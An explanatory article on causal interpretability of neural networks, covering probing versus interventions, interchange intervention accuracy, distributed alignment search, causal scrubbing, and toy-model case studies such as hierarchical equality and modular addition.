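# Why causal interpretability has moved only partly from toy models to layer-by-layer computation in large language models

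## What a causal test of a network's internal computation is

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the network predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can follow every multiplication from input to output, but this doesn't provide the step-by-step explanation most people want, for example, that the network compares two items, keeps the result, and uses it later to choose the answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations, and causal interpretability tests them by experiment. A researcher proposes what some part of the network's internal state represents, changes that part, and checks whether the network then behaves as the explanation predicts.

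Researchers have used causal tests to fully explain the computation in some toy models, which are small networks trained on or built for a synthetic task with a known rule. In large language models, they have mostly explained one quantity at one layer, or narrow tasks with templated prompts, though a few studies from 2025 and 2026 follow several steps through very large models. How far the method has carried over depends a good deal on what a single causal experiment can establish.

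### Where a transformer keeps information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms that interpretability researchers still use. Each token position has one vector throughout the network, and every layer takes that vector as input and adds something to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

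A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head reads from the stream at one token and adds what it read to the stream at another. The MLP then processes each position separately, passing its vector through a bank of simple non-linear units (neurons) and adding the result back to the stream. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 such layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so layer 40 can still use a quantity that layer 10 computed. A researcher can pause the computation after any layer, alter the vector, and run the remaining layers on the altered vector.

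A quantity such as "these two objects are the same" usually doesn't sit in a single coordinate of the vector or in a single neuron. Layers read from the stream and add to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to match would leave the network's behavior unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons of the earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by about 100 to one. With so few dimensions available, a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Millière and Buckner discuss this overlap, called superposition, in *Interventionist Methods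 for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. One consequence is that single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

A quantity can still have a subspace more or less to itself: a line, a plane or some higher-dimensional slice through the space of possible vectors, usually at an angle to the coordinate axes. The assumption that networks store information this way is the linear representation hypothesis. In the simple form that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives, the state *h* is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that the state encodes:

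$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

In older word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector represented gender.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples refute the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some small recurrent networks store a symbol's position in the length of a vector whose direction encodes the symbol's identity. The circle is a mild problem for methods that look for subspaces, because it lies in a plane, which is a subspace, but storage by length is a serious one. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew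 of no case in a pretrained large language model where a causally relevant variable needed a non-linear description. The weak version is safer but, as Lee and colleagues complain, close to unfalsifiable. The mathematical arguments for linearity that they review cover only a model's last layer.

The evidence for the middle layers is empirical, and finding it depends on choosing the right quantity to predict. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear predictors trained to tell black discs from white ones using the transformer's internal state were 62 to 75% accurate. When researchers instead trained predictors to tell "my disc" from "your disc", accuracy rose to 99%.

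### Decoding, causal effect and algorithm

A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a quantity off a network's state. A high score means that the quantity can be recovered from the state, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

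Experiments have found a gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 how to check whether a probe is learning the task on its own, by giving each word a random label and measuring how well the probe learns those labels. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's state and measured the damage to its predictions. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the property's importance to the task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites both this work and that of Ravichander and colleagues, who showed that a probe can score highly on properties the model does not need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, excludes plain probing from its definition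 of the field.

Recent experiments also suggest that a probe can decode information the network does not use. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could read many task variables off a network solving Sudoku, mazes and abstract grid puzzles, but deleting the decoded information did about as much harm as random deletions. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the model did use some of the features that a probe relied on, and deleting those flipped the model's output far more often than deleting an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe. So the model may use part of what a probe picks up, but the probe's weights do not show which part.

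To show that a quantity inside a network affects the output, a researcher has to intervene on it. In the standard method, activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's state replaced by the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. This result doesn't show what the information is, because the answer would change in the same way whether the component held the country, the capital, or the finished answer being passed to the output.

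A stronger claim is that the network uses the quantity as a specified algorithm does. Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers correctly. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum, and then adds the third. If so, the stored sum is 4 for the input (1, 3, 5) and 9 for (4, 5, 6). Replacing the first run's stored sum with the second's should then change the first run's output from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. If the network instead starts by adding the last two numbers, replacing that stored sum should give 1 + 11 = 12. Both hypotheses predict the same outputs when the network runs normally, so the intervention is needed to distinguish them.

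*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) is a good example of keeping these claims separate when the results are awkward. It studies signals that a probe can read from a language model while the model writes out its reasoning. An attempt to push the model's layer-20 states towards a chosen candidate answer failed the experiment's own validity check, and the paper draws no causal conclusion from it in either direction. Swapping entire states between runs changed which candidate the model mentioned next but had little effect on its final answer. The paper does not claim to have isolated a decision variable, which would require meeting the stricter conditions of causal abstraction.

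### High-level models and interchange interventions

Those conditions are easiest to see on a task that recurs throughout this literature, hierarchical equality. Psychologists have long used it to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The input is four objects, and the answer is true when both pairs match or both pairs differ:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

The natural algorithm computes *left* (whether the first two objects are the same) and *right* (whether the last two are), then checks whether they are equal. A high-level model is an algorithm like this written as variables, with a rule for computing each from the others. *Left* and *right* are the model's intermediate variables, which it computes between input and output.

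Testing the algorithm on a network requires an alignment, which pairs each variable with a place in the network. A place is specified by a layer, a subspace and, if the network has them, a token position. Researchers then perform an interchange intervention using two inputs, a base and a source. They run the network on the source and record the state at the place aligned with *left*. They then run it on the base, replace the state at that place with the recorded one, and let the rest of the network run. They do the same in the high-level model, where the result is known in advance, and compare the outputs.

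| Run of the high-level model | *left* | *right* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | true | false | false |
| Source (D, E, F, F) | false | true | false |
| Base with the source's *left* | false | false | true |

This pair of inputs makes a demanding test because each gives false on its own, so the network cannot reach the predicted answer from the base or the source alone. It has to combine the source's first pair with the base's second. The intervention also makes the state misrepresent the network's input in a controlled way, since it now encodes "different" for A and A. Geiger, Harding and Icard count the possibility of such misrepresentation among the conditions for saying that a state represents anything.

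One agreement proves little, so researchers run many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of interventions on which the two outputs agree. For *M* pairs of base *b* and source *s*,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\{\text{network output after swap} = \text{high-level output after swap}\}$$

where the indicator **1** counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. If several variables change at once, each takes its value from its own source and the sum runs over all the combinations. When base and source are always the same input, nothing changes and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

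If the output agrees with the high-level model in 90 of 100 swaps, IIA is 0.90. With two possible outputs, guessing gives about 0.50, so 0.90 is four-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. Swapping a place that plays no part in the task also gives an IIA near 0.50, because the base output doesn't change. That output agrees with the high-level model whenever base and source share the same value of *left*, which happens in half of a balanced set of pairs.

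The choice of pairs also matters, because a high IIA is evidence for an algorithm only against the alternatives that those pairs can rule out. For example, a rival high-level model could store only the identity of the first object and do all the comparing in the last step. It would solve the task perfectly. It would also make the same prediction as the equality algorithm for the pair in the table, because replacing the first A with D makes the first two objects differ and turns the output true. The source (D, D, F, F) separates the two models. Its *left* is true, like the base's, so the equality algorithm predicts that the output stays false, while the rival predicts that importing D still turns it true.

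Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model, and $\tau$ for the translation that the alignment provides from network states to values of high-level variables. In the simplest notation, $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ when

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

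for every input *x* and every intervention *i* that the alignment covers. Intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. The relation either holds or fails, and in trained networks it rarely holds exactly, which is why researchers work with the graded IIA.

The ideas behind this test predate its use on neural networks. Philosophers of science such as James Woodward analysed causation through interventions: X causes Y if some manipulation of X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y. Philosophers of mind have argued since Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s about when a physical system counts as running a computation. In causal modelling, Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019) worked out when a coarse causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one. Geiger, Richardson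 and Potts applied an early version of the test to language models in 2020, in a study of how networks judge whether one sentence follows from another, and Vig and colleagues used closely related interventions the same year. Papers in 2021 and 2022 then developed the theory for neural networks and introduced IIA as a measure.

### Distributed alignment search

That early work paired variables with groups of neurons and tested candidate groups one by one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a tiny example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to show how this can miss a structure that is clearly present. Their network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is true when the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8.

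On the base input (0, 1), the two hidden neurons have values −0.34 and 0.94. On the source input (1, 1), they have values 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron represented the first input, copying its value from source to base should make both inputs true, and so the output true. But the hidden values then sum to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs false. The network does represent each input separately, but along directions rotated 20 degrees from the neuron axes. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees before the swap turns the base into (0, 1) and the source into (1, 1), so each coordinate holds exactly one input. Copying the first coordinate from source to base then gives (1, 1). Rotated forward, this becomes 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs true.

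In a real network nobody knows the angle beforehand, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. For the variable *left* in hierarchical equality, one step of DAS runs as follows.

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and take the states $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen layer.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix *R*, the alignment map, which re-expresses each state in new coordinates. The first *k* of these are reserved for *left*.
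3. Replace those *k* coordinates of the base with the source's, and leave the rest of the base as it was.
4. Rotate back, put the result into the base run, and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the output with the one that the high-level model gives after the same swap, and adjust *R* to shrink the difference.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which $P_1$ keeps the reserved coordinates and sets the others to zero, and $P_0$ does the reverse:

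$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R h_b + P_1 R h_s\right)$$

Step 5 adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, the same gradual error reduction that trains networks, repeated over many pairs. Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. Two variables get separate blocks of coordinates that cannot overlap. In the original method, the researcher chooses the layer and the number *k*. *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024) explains a later variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

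On a small network trained for hierarchical equality, DAS reached a best IIA of 1.00 for *left* and *right* together, against 0.73 for the best alignment with groups of neurons. But DAS searches for a rotation that makes the network match the researcher's hypothesis, so some of the match could come from the search itself. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Restricting the map to a rotation limits how much of the match the search can produce by itself. Some restriction is essential, because Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that with arbitrary invertible maps, under mild conditions, any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it.

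## What would show that a large model runs an algorithm layer by layer

Researchers have not agreed on a test for this. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, complains that most studies use ad hoc evaluations with no shared theory behind them, which makes it hard to measure progress or compare techniques. Still, the theory of causal abstraction implies most of what a good test should include. The claim is that the network holds an ordered set of intermediate variables at identified layers and computes each one from those before it. To support that claim in full, a study would need to show seven things:

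1. Every intermediate variable has a known place in the network: a layer or range of layers, a token position and a subspace.
2. The places come in the right order of depth, with the inputs to a step before its result.
3. Interchange interventions give the predicted output when they change one variable and also when they change several at once.
4. Changing an earlier variable changes the later one inside the network, as well as the output.
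5. The earlier variable affects the output only through the variables that the algorithm puts in between.
6. Rival algorithms score worse on the same tests, and so do untrained networks.
7. The result holds on inputs that played no part in finding the places, and on a stated share of natural text.

### A sum tested at two depths

Suppose again that a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*. This example is hypothetical. The high-level model has two intermediate variables: the partial sum *a* + *b*, and the total, which the last step outputs. On the base input 2, 3, 4, the partial sum is 5 and the total is 9. On the source input 1, 7, 6, they are 8 and 14. If the hypothesis is correct, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's should give 8 + 4 = 12.

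An output of 12 is good evidence about the partial sum, but little evidence about how the network gets from there to the answer. Imagine a network that computes the whole three-number sum in one step at a place *T*. It also computes *a* + *b* twice, at places *P* and *Q*, and outputs *T* + *P* − *Q*. On ordinary inputs *P* and *Q* cancel, so the answers are right. Swapping *P* gives 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts for the partial sum. Swapping *T* gives 14, as it predicts for the total. Both variables would get a perfect IIA on every pair of inputs, yet *T* doesn't depend on *P*, so the network never computes the total from the partial sum.

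Two further tests expose this. In one, the researcher swaps the partial sum, lets the network continue, and records the state at the place aligned with the total. If that state now represents 12, copying it into a fresh run on 6, 1, 1 should change the output from 8 to 12. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the copied state comes from a run that already contains an intervention. Training a probe to detect the 12 would take less work, but the intervention also tests whether later layers can use the copied state.

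In the other test, the researcher swaps the partial sum while holding the total at 9. In the algorithm, the partial sum affects the output only through the total, so the output should stay at 9. If the output changes anyway, statisticians call the change a direct effect, meaning one that bypasses the variable held fixed.

| Intervention on the base run (2, 3, 4) | Output if the hypothesis is true | Output of the *T* + *P* − *Q* network |
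|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| Swap in the partial sum 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Swap in the total 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Swap in the partial sum 8, then copy the resulting total into a run on 6, 1, 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Swap in the partial sum 8 and hold the total at 9 | 9 | 12 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only outputs. If the high-level model has just one intermediate variable, perfect agreement on every interchange intervention is enough to establish a causal abstraction. With several variables it isn't, because the high-level model can contain links, or even whole steps, that the network lacks, as long as they don't affect the outputs tested.

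In a 2025 workshop poster, *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris ask for the same kind of internal evidence. Their example is Turkish, where the vowels of a suffix have to harmonize with those of the word it attaches to. They argue that if a model really encodes that rule, stimulating its harmony feature should change a specific internal variable.

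### Places, order and other paths

A study that locates the partial sum but not the total shows only that the later layers turn 8 and 4 into 12, which a lookup table could also do. Researchers need to locate every variable because each one they miss leaves part of the network unexplained. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, since researchers may have tested the wrong alignments, as Stanford AI Lab notes.

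The order of depth matters because, within a single pass, a transformer layer can read only what earlier layers have written. If swaps of the total start working at layer 10 and swaps of the partial sum only at layer 20, the total cannot depend on the partial sum. The order is harder to judge because a variable can stay in the residual stream long after the network has used it, so the useful measurement is the range of layers over which a swap changes the output. For the partial sum, that range should begin where the network computes it and end about where swaps of the total start working, since changing the partial sum after the network has used it should do nothing.

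Joint interventions are necessary because a network can store the same information in several places. Suppose a network determines whether a number lies between 5 and 10 by computing the full answer in five places and taking the majority. In a false account of this network, two places check "at least 5", two check "at most 10", one checks both, and the output is yes when at least four of the five checks pass. This account gives the right output for every ordinary input. It also passes every test that swaps the value in only one place, because such a swap never changes the output in either the network or the account.

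Changing two places at once tells them apart. With 1 as the base and 7 as the source, swapping both "at least 5" places gives four passes out of five, so the false account predicts yes. In the real network only two of five copies have changed, and it still says no. (Joint swaps also mix states from different inputs, and can produce combinations that no ordinary input would, which is a problem of its own.)

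Duplicates are another reason to test other paths separately. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a DeepMind paper, reports that when researchers disable one set of attention heads in a language model, other heads become more important. Researchers can therefore learn much less than they might expect about a component's direct contribution to the output by removing it. A swap can also fail because a backup restores the old answer, even if the hypothesis is right about the main route.

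Path patching, which Geiger and colleagues treat as a kind of recursive interchange intervention, gives finer control. The researcher lets the changed state of one component reach only a chosen receiver, while freezing other components at their base values. In the addition example, this could show whether the partial sum passes directly to the location that holds the total or goes through a component that the hypothesis omits.

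### Rivals, untrained networks and new inputs

The rival algorithm that adds the last two numbers first is easy to rule out, since swapping its stored sum would give 15 instead of 12. A rival that stores *a* and *b* separately in the same subspace and adds all three numbers at the end is harder to rule out. Swapping the pair (2, 3) for (1, 7) also gives 12, and this rival matches the partial-sum algorithm on every other pair of inputs, so more swaps of the same kind can't distinguish them. But if *a* and *b* are stored separately, a researcher should be able to swap *a* alone inside that subspace and get 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. If a serious search for such a swap fails, the partial sum becomes the better explanation.

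The comparison with untrained networks guards against crediting the model with a result that the search method produced. DAS can beat chance on random weights when the hidden layer is wide enough, and large language models have very wide layers. *Interpretability science* argues more generally that a single score is hard to interpret without a reference score and some idea of how much the score varies. But none of these comparisons can show that an explanation is the only one that fits.

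A variable must also be tested on new inputs, because it might exist only on the inputs researchers used to find it. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child can also tell up from down but fails when arrows replace the faces, then the child's mental representation is at best of sameness of facial expression, not sameness in general. More powerful search methods increase the risk because they can overfit more easily. Geiger and colleagues also describe an encouraging result for language models on a task that asks whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of the task, such as a price in Turkish lira.

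This requirement is hardest to meet on natural text. Prompts such as "The sum of 2, 3 and 4 is" test only how a model handles that template, and the same model might add differently when the numbers appear in an invoice or a story. A study that reported that its explanation covered 98% of cases on the template and 30% of sums in ordinary web pages would be more useful than one that reported only the 98%. The second figure can be low, but without it nobody can tell how much of the model's arithmetic the explanation covers.

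### Why good steps can make a poor whole

Suppose an algorithm has five steps, and each step passes its own test on 90% of inputs. If the failures are independent, the share of inputs on which all five succeed is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. If no two steps ever fail on the same input, the share is only 50%, because five separate tenths are missing. If all the failures fall on the same inputs, it is 90%. The individual scores therefore leave the joint score anywhere between 50% and 90%, and only a joint test can narrow that down. To reach 90% overall with independent failures, each step would need to succeed about 98% of the time.

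The problem can be worse when there are only two possible answers, because a step that works on 80% of inputs and is right by chance on half the rest also scores 0.90. Five independent steps like that would all work on only 33% of inputs.

Tiny errors can also grow from step to step. Suppose a low-level program simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the proposed explanation is the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Given the same input, any single step produces almost the same result in both. But a double pendulum is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulations end up in completely different positions. The explanation would look nearly perfect if we checked individual steps, but wrong if we checked the final output. A study of a long computation should report both results. This problem applies directly to a study, discussed later, of how a large model tracks characters'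 beliefs in a story, because that study tests several linked variables.

### Causal scrubbing

The interventions described so far change something that should matter and check that the output changes as predicted. With causal scrubbing, which the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research introduced in 2022, researchers instead use a hypothesis to list the internal states they could replace without affecting the network's behavior, then replace them and check whether the behavior stays the same. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the aim as evaluating claims about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it.

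On the sum, with 2, 3, 4 as the base, scrubbing would go roughly like this:

1. Replace the state at the partial sum's place with its state on an input such as 4, 1, 9, where the first two numbers also add up to 5.
2. Take *c* from another input whose third number is 4.
3. Replace everything that the hypothesis leaves out with its state on random inputs.
4. Check that the output is still 9.

The full method works backwards from the output and repeats these replacements at every connection. It would quickly show that the *T* + *P* − *Q* network doesn't fit the hypothesis, because the hypothesis does not include *Q*. Replacing *Q* alone with its value on 8, 2, 7 changes the output from 9 to 9 + 5 − 10 = 4. An ordinary interchange intervention leaves *Q* as it was in the base run, so *Q* can still contribute to the predicted answers.

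Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects. Scrubbing uses the high-level model only to decide which replacements should be harmless, and never intervenes on that model. A hypothesis that copies the entire input forward at every step and never computes an answer therefore passes, because it treats all the information as relevant and so allows no replacements. Causal abstraction rejects this hypothesis because its output doesn't match the network's. Scrubbing, however, can reveal errors that ordinary interchange interventions miss, because it gives each path through the network its own copy of the parts along it and can therefore mix states from more inputs. The computing time for this can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

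A third approach checks only whether each variable correctly determines the next one. It catches invented steps that tests of the output would miss. But if a network computes something twice and averages the results, an explanation that includes only one of the two computations can pass this local check. Combining the approaches would give a stricter test than any one alone, and the seven requirements above roughly combine them.

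An explanation can also include parts that contribute little. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal statistical tests to claims about circuits, the subsets of a network that supposedly produce a behavior. For two published circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

Researchers usually report scrubbing results as the percentage of loss recovered, where loss measures prediction error. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the intact one, and 0% means it does no better than if its answers had been shuffled among the inputs. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses this measure for attention heads that continue repeated sequences in a small language model. It takes all the replacements for each text from a single other text, so the replaced parts are at least consistent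 with one another.

The percentage of loss recovered can make an explanation look more accurate than it is. Redwood Research also applied scrubbing to a tiny transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The broad claims of its explanation recovered 88 to 93% of the loss, and a more detailed version recovered 72%. But the loss for the detailed version was 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a model that ignored the string and always predicted a 26% chance of balance would have had a loss of about 0.57. The researchers still thought the explanation was meaningful, partly because the network is so confident that each mistake adds a lot to the loss, and they may well be right.

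### How complete an explanation needs to be

Many uses of interpretability don't need all seven requirements. Someone who wants to change one behavior may need only one variable that reliably controls it. Stricter tests also make an acceptable explanation harder to find, or require it to include parts of the network that few people care about. They can even be counterproductive when an explanation is meant to detect unusual behavior. Such an explanation has to fail when the network does something unusual, so it shouldn't cover every mechanism the network has.

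Geiger and colleagues build this flexibility into the theory of approximate abstraction. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between the network's result and the algorithm's, which interventions to include, and how to summarize the errors. They can then set a cutoff for acceptable error. In one of their examples, the detailed system adds whole numbers and the simplified one adds only multiples of ten. For 17 + 25, the detailed system gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the simplified one adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The two differ by 10 whenever the last digits carry, and the average error is 4.5. That may be acceptable for estimating the size of a crowd but not for filling in a tax return. An average can also hide a few very large errors, so an earlier version of the theory by Beckers and colleagues used the largest error instead.

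A less accurate explanation can be the better one. If a network wrongly classifies one pair of different objects as equal, a high-level model with an exception for that pair will fit the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the plain equality algorithm may still explain more, because it is simpler, may predict better on new cases, and lets researchers describe the exception as an error.

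These are good reasons to accept partial explanations, but they don't make those explanations evidence for a whole algorithm. Which requirements a study can skip depends on what it claims and how the result will be used. A researcher looking for a useful way to understand or influence a model's behavior can tolerate an unknown second path to the output, but an auditor who must rule out other routes to a dangerous decision cannot.

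## Experiments on small models with known tasks

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining how a network works when the network is small enough to analyze completely and retrain repeatedly. The tasks have exact answers, so researchers can easily write down an algorithm the network might be using, but several of these networks turned out to use a different algorithm.

### Two variables in one layer

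Geiger and colleagues first used DAS on a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved hierarchical equality perfectly, even for objects it had never seen. They searched each layer for *left* and *right*, and also tested two rival algorithms. One computes only *left* and does everything else in a single final step. The other, described earlier, stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives the IIA for the largest subspaces they tried at this width, where chance is about 0.50.

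| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Left* and *right* | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| *Left* only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The equality algorithm fits the first layer perfectly and hardly fits the second at all. These scores may be slightly flattering, since each is the best of three searches and comes from the same pairs that trained the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment with a network of the same size and also found that linear maps did worse with depth, although their scores fell substantially only in the third layer. (The fall disappears with non-linear maps, for reasons that belong with the proofs discussed later.)

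Some fall is unavoidable in the original network, because its output depends on a weighted sum of the third layer's neurons. If *left* and *right* had separate subspaces there, each could only add its own amount to the score for "true". If *left* adds $a$ when it is true and $a'$ when it is false, and *right* likewise adds $b$ or $b'$, then $a + b$ and $a' + b'$ would both have to be high enough for the output "true", while $a + b'$ and $a' + b$ would both have to be too low. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two, so the network has to compare *left* with *right* before the third layer finishes.

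Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the subspace for *left* held the result of a comparison or the identities of the two objects, which the model would compare later. They trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity inside that subspace, and it scored 0.51, no better than chance.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. The researchers had fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. At layer 9, DAS found a perfect alignment (an IIA of 1.00) with an algorithm that stores whether the sentences contain a negation and whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace for entailment split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. So the perfect alignment had made it look as if BERT had already compared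 the two words, when it was still storing them separately at that layer.

The equality result is therefore strong evidence about what the first layer holds, but the experiment couldn't test whether changing one intermediate step changes the next. The network computes *left* and *right* in parallel, and comparing them gives the output, so there is no later intermediate variable.

### Adding on a circle

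Modular addition involves more steps. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a clock with 113 hours. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They trained it on 30% of these and worked out its algorithm largely by reading its weights.

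The algorithm places each number on several circles at once. On each circle, a number *a* sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. The network then adds the two inputs by adding their angles:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and MLP multiply and combine these to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. If we call the two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the formulas are the ones taught in school trigonometry:

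$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. The output matrices use the same kind of identity to compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer *c*. This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum.
4. The network adds up these scores over all its circles and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

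The network needs several circles because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, that wrong answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked each stage separately. The matrix from the neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the sine or cosine of the summed angle explains 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. One stage earlier, simple polynomials in the sines and cosines of a single frequency describe 433 of the 512 neurons well.

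They then replaced those 433 neurons with the algorithm's polynomials, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the parts of the output that depend on the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been adding noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

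This is much closer to a complete account than the equality result. It gives a formula for each stage, covers most of the neurons and applies to every possible input. It did not use interchange interventions, but replacing activity with a formula is also a demanding test, because the formula has to produce the right values without copying them from another run. The main gap is the remaining 79 neurons, which the polynomials describe less well.

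The explanation also accounted for grokking, a delayed improvement that appeared during training. The network quickly got every training example right but did badly on new ones until around 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly improved. Nanda and colleagues followed the algorithm as it formed by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network first memorized its examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually built the circular algorithm while its accuracy on new inputs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when the network then shed the memorized answers, so accuracy alone would have made the learning look sudden.

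### Two algorithms for the same sums

Not every network trained on modular addition learns the circular algorithm, even though it suits the task naturally. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and it learned the algorithm above, which they call Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input. This network also arranged the numbers on circles, but then processed them differently.

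Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. Multiplying is much harder without input-dependent attention, so the second network averaged the two points on the circle instead. On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3, 12 + 1 and 4 + 9 all give 1, and the midpoints between the numbers in each pair all fall on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which is why the method is called Pizza.

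The midpoint has a weakness that the Clock algorithm doesn't share. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, as are 2 and 8, and 3 and 9. All three midpoints fall exactly at the centre, although the correct answers are 8, 10 and 12. More generally, the farther apart the two inputs are on the circle, the closer the midpoint is to the centre and the weaker the signal. This shows up as an extra factor in the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer *c*:

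$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

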